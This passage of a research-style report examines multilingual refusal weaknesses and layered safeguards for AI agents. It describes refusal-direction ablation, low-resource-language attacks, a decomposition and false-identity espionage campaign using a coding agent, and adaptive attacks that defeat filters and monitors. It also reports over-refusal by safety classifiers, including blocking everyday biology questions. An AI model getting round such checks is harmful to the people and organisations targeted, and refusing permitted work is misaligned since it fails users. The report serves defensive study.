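Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated Wang and colleagues' experiment on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with three languages they had not covered. Before any change, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Removing the English direction raised compliance to at least 97% in all four. Removing a direction calculated from Belarusian raised it to 90–97%, so a language with fairly few resources can share the refusal mechanism.

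The Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English, where compliance rose only to 5.9%. The Tajik direction raised it to 33.2%. Since compliance in Bashkir and Tajik was already very high, Ivanova calculated how much of the remaining room each change used:

effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Ivanova concludes that sharing is a matter of degree, and that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably change refusals in any language tested. The claim about Tajik is a little too strong, because removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, 63% of the possible increase.

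The way researchers calculate these directions may contribute to the weak results. If a model answers nearly every harmful request in Tajik, the average over those requests contains little information about what happens when it refuses. The choice of layer also matters. Ivanova used layer 30 for English and Belarusian, but the Bashkir direction resembled the English one most around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25. A study that measures only one layer could miss a signal that is present in another.

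These experiments used a single model, and nobody involved was a native speaker of the three languages. Ivanova checked the machine translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about Bashkir. Evidence on larger commercial models is also limited because outsiders can't inspect their activations.

### How much of the gap comes from pretraining

Shen and colleagues tried to find the stage at which the gap appears. They first tested Llama 2 7B without alignment training on translated harmful requests. They judged 77.4% of its relevant answers harmful in high-resource languages and 80.4% in low-resource ones. Before alignment training, then, the model was unsafe in both groups, with little difference between them.

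| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harmful answers, high-resource | Harmful answers, low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Before alignment training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Trained on safe answers in several languages | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| The same, then trained with a multilingual reward model | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Alignment training helped high-resource languages more than low-resource ones, creating a gap between them. Shen and colleagues found this even when they used the same examples in every language, so they ruled out an imbalance in the alignment data as the cause. They concluded that the model probably had not learned enough about the low-resource languages during pretraining to benefit from alignment training in them.

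Their direct test of this explanation gave it only weak support. They applied the same safety training to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on multilingual text. The rate of harmful answers fell by 2.4 points in both groups, from 70.6% to 68.2% in low-resource languages and from 57.4% to 55.0% in high-resource ones, so the gap stayed the same. Poor translations could also have caused part of the difference. Even if a translated collection has as many examples in Igbo as in French, a model can learn much less from the Igbo ones if they are badly translated.

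Li, Yong and Bach (2024) found in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* that English training could carry over surprisingly well. They trained models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, and measured how often a model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. Across 17 languages, this rate fell on average from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a small multilingual model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B.

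"Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages" found that training a model in English to avoid toxic text also made it less toxic in other languages. The paper traced this to parts of the network that respond to toxic prompts in many languages and make toxic words more likely in all of them. English training made these parts less active. Toxicity fell more in languages where the model was better at matching a sentence with its English translation. In the multilingual model mGPT, it fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech.

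This result is compatible with Shen and colleagues' explanation, because none of the 17 languages was as short of text as Igbo or Kamba, and avoiding toxic wording is a different task from recognising that a politely worded request has a harmful purpose. Both studies suggest that English training helps most where a model already represents another language in much the same way as English. More pretraining text could make the representations more similar, but ALMA's results suggest that adding a modest amount may not be enough.

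### Adversarial training in several languages

Developers could make refusals more robust by training a model against attacks in many languages. In MULBERE, Dunca and colleagues did this with Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. During training, they altered the model's internal activations to push it towards harmful answers, while the model learned to refuse anyway. They alternated this with training on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. They trained it in English, Spanish, Korean, Arabic, Swahili and Amharic, and tested it in those languages plus Mandarin, Greek and Vietnamese.

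The reported 75% reduction in successful attacks matches the published results for the better of the method's two versions, which lowered the average success rate across all nine languages from 4.1% to 1.0%. The other version lowered the average by only about 53%. The attacks were plain harmful requests, which Llama 2 already refused more than 94% of the time in every language, so the test doesn't show how well the method would withstand a determined attacker.

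The results for low-resource languages are even less informative. Before the new training, the measured attack success rate was only 0.5% in Swahili and 0.4% in Amharic, roughly a tenth of the English rate, but the grader was unreliable in both languages. Dunca and colleagues also translated the test requests with a free model that had often produced nonsense when they used it to translate the chat data into low-resource languages. Some attacks may therefore have failed because Llama 2 couldn't understand them, and the grader may have missed others that succeeded.

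The researchers used the free translator because the chat data was much larger than the attack data and a commercial service would have been too expensive. The version trained on translated chats did worse overall than the one trained on English chats, which the researchers blame on the bad translations. Scores on ordinary reasoning mostly stayed the same or improved slightly.

Training against attacks only in English raised the attack success rate from 4.5% to 6.1% in Spanish, from 5.5% to 6.9% in Mandarin, and even from 4.7% to 7.0% in English, although it lowered it in Greek and Vietnamese. A developer who tested the trained model in only one or two languages could easily reach the wrong conclusion about the rest.

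### Strengthening the signal without retraining

If a model's activations already reflect a request's harmfulness, but too weakly to trigger a refusal, developers may be able to adjust the model with few examples. Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier that reads the activations, then set its threshold for each language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. The software adds the refusal direction to the activations when the classifier labels a request harmful, and removes it when the label is harmless, to prevent unnecessary refusals.

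Across six low-resource languages and three models, this raised refusals of harmful requests from 43.9% to 67.2%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. Responses took at most 2.2% longer on average, and scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

Some results were poorer than the averages suggest. With Qwen2.5, the model still refused only 32% of harmful requests in Amharic. In Yoruba, it refused 49% of harmless requests, up from 40%. With Llama 3.1, using the classifier without any examples from the target language made the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

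Better thresholds won't fix all the remaining failures. On Gemma 2, 94% of them happened because the classifier missed the harmful request. On Qwen2.5, in 68% of the failures, the classifier caught the request and the software added the refusal direction, but the model answered anyway.

An attacker could also exploit the design. If the classifier labels a harmful request as harmless, the software removes any refusal signal the request produced, so the model may become more likely to answer. Aziz and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee resistance to adversarial prompts. The method also requires access to activations, so the developer of a closed model could use it but a customer could not.

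*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* proposes a similar method for Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa. The method applies the English direction while the model runs, because most African languages lack enough labelled data for retraining. Ivanova's results suggest that the English direction alone may not be enough. Adding it cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but compliance stayed at 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

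### Translating before screening

A provider can instead translate each message into English and pass the translation to an English filter. The main model still receives the original message, so a poor translation doesn't make its answer worse. This approach uses the best available filters and needs no new safety data in the other language.

The filter can catch a harmful request only if the translation preserves its meaning. If the translator does this for 80% of harmful requests and the filter catches 90% of those, it catches 72% overall. The worst case is when the model handles a language better than the translator does, because the filter then receives a garbled version of a request that the model can still answer.

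In agent tests by Hofman and colleagues, translating the tasks back into English closed only about half of the safety gap. This gives some indirect evidence, but the translated tasks went to the agent rather than to a filter.

Mixed languages and changed scripts make translation harder, because the software must first identify what needs translating and may then translate it badly. Screening every message this way adds a translation step to each turn of a conversation. For an agent, the screening would also have to cover the web pages and files it reads, which could be far longer than the user's request.

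### Multilingual classifiers

A classifier trained on several languages avoids the translation step, but it needs examples, and its quality varies with the model whose activations it reads. Aziz and colleagues tested their classifiers on two sets of requests not used in training, MultiJail and IndoSafety, which covers Indonesian languages. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful requests caught and the share of harmless ones passed. The best classifier on Gemma 2 scored 93% on MultiJail and 90% on IndoSafety. A classifier on Llama 3.1, calibrated with one example of each kind of request, scored 77% on MultiJail and 71% on IndoSafety.

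Examples from one low-resource language sometimes helped with others. On Gemma 2, a classifier calibrated on one such language had an average F1 score of 0.912 on that language and 0.908 on the other five. On Llama 3.1, the score dropped from 0.804 on the classifier's own language to 0.628 on the others. A developer therefore can't assume that a few examples in Swahili will also protect people who write in Khmer.

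Even 93% would be too low for a filter that blocks messages automatically. If the errors were evenly split, it would stop 7% of harmless requests. Current models already refuse too many harmless requests in some tests. *TukaBench* (2026), a test set for African languages, found that models often refused close to half of its harmless prompts, apparently because they reacted to dangerous-sounding words rather than to the meaning of the sentence. Refusal rates for these prompts did not differ clearly between English and the African languages, but irrelevant or incoherent answers were more common in the African languages.

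If developers label every answer without harmful information as safe, a classifier trained on those labels learns to treat nonsense in Igbo as safe. *AfriGuard* (2026) instead gives a low safety rating to answers that avoid harm only because the model misunderstood the request, and it rates the quality of the language separately. These labels are more useful, but applying them requires someone who knows the language well.

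### Native speakers and harm that depends on place

Native speakers can correct mistranslations and add requests that an English list would not contain. For their four African languages, Oppong and colleagues started with machine translations of Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of requests that a model should refuse. Native speakers corrected the translations, then rewrote them with local expressions and situations. They reviewed one another's work and settled disagreements by discussion. For Twi, the team also adapted locally written English prompts to a Ghanaian setting.

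This work is slow and can be distressing, since the annotators read and write harmful requests. All of them were co-authors of the study, and the researchers built a tool to limit their exposure. The resulting collection is still small. A company would need far more examples in far more languages, and would have to update them as slang and local events changed.

Local wording didn't always make requests harder for models to recognise. In Hausa and Twi, literal translations generally activated the English refusal direction more than localised versions did, but in Amharic on Qwen2.5, the localised versions activated it more. Across all four languages, the models gave standard refusal phrases a probability of about 1% for both kinds of request. That figure doesn't count refusals in unexpected words or languages, but it suggests that better translations alone won't make these models refuse.

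Native speakers' examples are most valuable for harms that depend on the place. A phrase may be an ordinary description in one country and an insult to an ethnic group in another, and an English translation may keep the literal meaning but lose the insult. A stronger refusal signal won't help if the model never learned that the phrase is harmful. Ivanova notes that neither automatic checks nor her own could guarantee that a translated request was as harmful to speakers of the target language as the original was in English.

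Laws and customs also differ, so people in two countries may reasonably disagree about what a model should refuse. A provider that applies one English-based standard everywhere will miss some local harms and block some requests that are acceptable where the user lives. Speakers of a language can help set these limits, but they won't always agree, and a language such as Swahili is spoken in several countries with different laws.

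## Combined attacks and layered safeguards

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group backed by the Chinese state and says that the group broke into a handful of its targets. The group got Claude to help by combining social engineering with a decomposition attack.

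### A false identity and split-up tasks

The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. Their software then divided each intrusion into technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave the tasks to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the software kept track of the whole operation.

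Each method made up for a weakness in the other. Some parts of a split-up intrusion still look suspicious, since few people other than security testers have a good reason to try a long list of passwords. The false identity supplied that reason. It might have failed with an agent that handled the whole operation, because honest testers don't sort a client's files by their intelligence value. Splitting the work probably kept much of this evidence out of any one agent's context.

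Claude's training to refuse harmful requests therefore failed, as did any check that judged one request at a time. Anthropic doesn't say which classifiers were running, but it improved its cybersecurity classifiers afterwards, which suggests that they had missed a lot. Anthropic eventually detected the operation because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the attackers' software made thousands of requests, several per second, which no human team could have matched. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

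Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that outside experts questioned how autonomous the operation was, and experts in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* say the claim is probably inflated. Anthropic's own account gives these doubts some support, since it describes how Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

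### Which safeguards can detect which attacks

Security specialists use the term "defence in depth" for combining several safeguards. It works best when each safeguard catches attacks that the others miss. The table shows which safeguards have a reasonable chance of detecting each of the four attack methods, and which are likely to fail together.

| Attack | Alignment training | Filter on the text of each message | Classifier on each tool call | Monitor of many steps or requests | Likely to fail together |
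|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in images | Often, for readable text in the best models | Only if software first extracts the text | Yes, if the action is plainly harmful | Sometimes, if the agent leaves the user's task | Training and text filters, when altered pixels replace words |
| Social engineering | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, unless the harm depends on a false claim | Sometimes, if the story changes | Training and tool-call classifiers, when both accept the same false claim |
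| Decomposition attack | Rarely, if the task is well split | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, if it can link the parts | Every safeguard that judges one part at a time |
| Low-resource languages | Less often than in English | Not if it reads only English | Often, because commands look the same in every language | Only if it handles the language | Training and filters built mostly on English |

The espionage group used two of these methods at once. A monitor that linked the tasks could still have detected the pattern, which did eventually expose the operation. Stateful defences of this kind are needed most, because the other three safeguards in the table are all weak against well-split tasks.

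### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the second misses a tenth of what gets past the first, so 1% of attacks get past both. If they fail on exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing and 10% get through. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula that also covers the cases in between:

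share that gets past both = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two safeguards' miss rates on the same set of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the safeguards always fail together. If both miss rates are 10%, the share of attacks that get past both safeguards is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, or 5.5% when ρ is 0.5.

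The failures of two screens can be highly correlated if both read only English. Suppose a provider receives 100 harmful requests, 92 in English and eight in Yoruba. Its English-only screen misses two of the English requests and all eight in Yoruba, a miss rate of 10%. The provider then adds a second English-only screen with the same miss rates. Even if the two screens fail independently on English requests, all eight Yoruba requests get past both, so about 8% of attacks succeed, compared with 1% if the screens failed independently on all requests. If the provider instead added a multilingual classifier that caught 70% of the Yoruba requests, only two or three would get through.

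The attacker also chooses the mix of languages. Someone who discovers the gap can write every request in Yoruba, and both English screens will miss them all.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, used 560 dangerous agent actions to measure how often real safeguards fail together. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their failures had been independent, 1.1% would have got past both, but 5.2% did, a correlation of about 0.43. Fixed rules that looked for patterns in each action's text missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of the judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. A provider that already has one judge may therefore gain more from adding a less accurate safeguard of a different kind than from adding another judge.

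Improving one safeguard also doesn't necessarily improve the whole defence. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rules' miss rate fell by a fifth, but they caught no more of the actions that three judges together had missed.

No attacker in Yang's test adapted to the safeguards, but someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The rules missed 52.9% of the actions in a collection from an area they didn't target.

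Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attacks to test seven safeguards on two small models from 2023. Four did almost nothing to stop adversarial prompts. The best, a safety classifier, cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%, but it let through 19% of another kind of attack that had a thirtieth of the search budget. The safeguards' failures were correlated, although the researchers couldn't tell how much of this came from shared weaknesses and how much from some requests being easier to get answered. A correlation measured against one attacker is therefore a poor guide to how the same safeguards will do against another.

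### Two large tests from 2025

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public challenge that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, in 44 scenarios with 22 models. More than 60,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model broke its rules for every type of harmful behaviour tested. Counted by session rather than by attempt, attacks planted in outside content succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%.

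Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on others too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. A developer who adds a layer of defence by using one model to check another from the same family may therefore find that a single attack gets past both.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences, including special prompts, extra training and filters. The creators of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers who adapted to each defence raised the rate above 90% for most of them. Against one defence, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

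Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks either, although Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unskilled attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search for attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in every case.

The attackers had plenty of computing power, and the automated search received each filter's confidence score after every try. Real attackers often lack these advantages. Most of the defences came from academic research, so the results don't show how often commercial products of the time failed.

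### What has changed since

The best commercial agents now resist fixed attacks much better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs in July 2026 to test coding agents with browser access. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. With auto mode's probes and action classifier on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with OpenAI's automatic review and 19.03% without it. OpenAI has since released a new version of that review.

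Without auto mode, attacks on the Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. The models themselves therefore account for most of this result, and the test provides little evidence of how much the outer layers add.

It also doesn't repeat the test by Nasr and colleagues, because Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. Gray Swan's stronger version of Shade, which had been optimised on the test scenarios, still sometimes succeeded against Fable 5.1 with probes on.

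Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode's classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. In a set of attacks that Anthropic had never received, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. An independent stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a much higher miss rate in auto mode than Anthropic had reported, partly because the classifier didn't check edits to files.

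### Limits that hold when an attack succeeds

Some controls still work after an attacker has fooled the model. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls these controls deterministic, in contrast to classifiers, which can only make an attack less likely to succeed.

The simplest limit is to give an agent fewer permissions. An agent that only summarises an inbox doesn't need permission to send email or delete files. Some developers also offer a logged-out mode, in which a browser agent works without the user's passwords, or let users grant one-time access to sensitive information.

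To steal private data through an agent, an attacker usually needs the agent to read untrusted content, have access to the data and communicate with the outside world. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that no agent have all three abilities in one session without human supervision or another reliable check. Meta broadens the last ability to include any action that changes something, so the rule also covers attacks that trick an agent into deleting files.

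Meta applies the rule to an email with a hidden instruction to forward private messages. The developer can stop this attack by restricting any one of the three abilities.

| Ability the developer restricts | How | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reading untrusted content | The agent processes email only from trusted senders | The instruction never reaches the agent |
| Access to private data | The agent runs in a test environment without real email | The agent has nothing worth stealing |
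| Acting on the outside world | The agent writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The agent can't forward the emails unnoticed |

All three restrictions make the agent less useful, since people want an email assistant to read messages from strangers, know about their affairs and send replies. Sometimes the agent's abilities can change during a task instead. For example, it can research on the web and then lose its outside connection before it opens private files. CaMeL is more flexible because its rules apply to each piece of data.

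Meta says the rule doesn't prevent lesser harms, such as the agent giving its user false information because of an injected instruction. An exception in the rules can also undo the protection, as when PromptArmor got files out of Claude Cowork through an address that Cowork's sandbox allowed.

Limits on an agent's permissions protect users from third parties, but they help much less when the user is the attacker, because the attacker then chooses which tools to connect. The espionage group ran Claude with its own tools, so its members probably did not restrict what those tools could do.

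### Human confirmation and habitual approval

A person who checks an action before it happens can catch an error that the model and its classifiers missed. But coding agents ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People evidently pay more attention to occasional questions about the overall direction of the work than to frequent requests to approve individual commands.

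Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research company run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each tester's session, the company changed the on-screen text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

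These figures also show that human testers would have added little to the classifier, mainly because they approved nearly everything. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught six of those, so using both would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The combined rate would have been 9.5% if their failures had been independent. Some overlap in their failures therefore also made the result slightly worse.

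Anthropic was making the case for auto mode when it published this study, and the design probably favours its product. The testers worked in a special environment, not on their own projects, and had less to lose from a mistake. Even so, they would have to be much more careful on their own projects to close the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that confirmation prompts can create an illusion of oversight when users just click through them. Users should answer more carefully if an agent asks only before serious or irreversible actions, but the agent then needs a reliable way to identify those actions. Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to production systems by hand.

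### The cost in refused honest work

Every added safeguard can also block honest requests. If two safeguards each wrongly block 5% of honest requests, together they block 5% if they block the same ones and 9.75% if their errors are independent. Independent errors help the safeguards catch more attacks but also make them block more honest requests, so a provider can't simply choose the safeguards that disagree most. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that their full set of seven safeguards refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with 60% predicted from measurements of each safeguard alone.

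No company could sell a product that refused so much. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the classifiers passed requests to an older model in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Pulls Back Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Models* (2026). The classifiers affected some subjects far more than others. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results.

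In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which cut the number of biology requests passed to another model by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the other model, so professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for much of their work. Anthropic plans to give them access through a separate programme for trusted users. The decision to answer a request would then depend partly on who is asking, as it would with the identity checks that could limit decomposition attacks.

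Blocking fewer requests might let more attacks through, but the early biology classifier was so broad that better training could remove many false alarms without weakening protection against dangerous requests. Anthropic says the new version still generally blocks harmful and ambiguous requests, but the company has not published how often the classifier misses them.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

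Anthropic released both models on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company couldn't check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

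Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*, reports the government's explanation that a trusted partner, which turned out to be Amazon, had found what it considered a way around Fable 5's safeguards that gave users the abilities of Mythos 5.

Anthropic disagreed, saying that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and revealed only minor weaknesses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same weaknesses. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an attack, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but they bear directly on how much danger the technique added.

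Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a technique that got slightly past them would reach only low-risk material. It calls this a safety margin, and says Amazon's technique got slightly past the classifiers and reached only low-risk material. The government was still right that the safeguards had let through something they were supposed to block.

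Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts ordinary coding work more often. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on standards for future models. The suspension also raised legal questions about whether export controls can govern access to an AI model.

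Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google began to draft a common scale for jailbreak severity. The proposed scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the technique that led to the suspension would score very low on added capability, though probably higher on ease of use.
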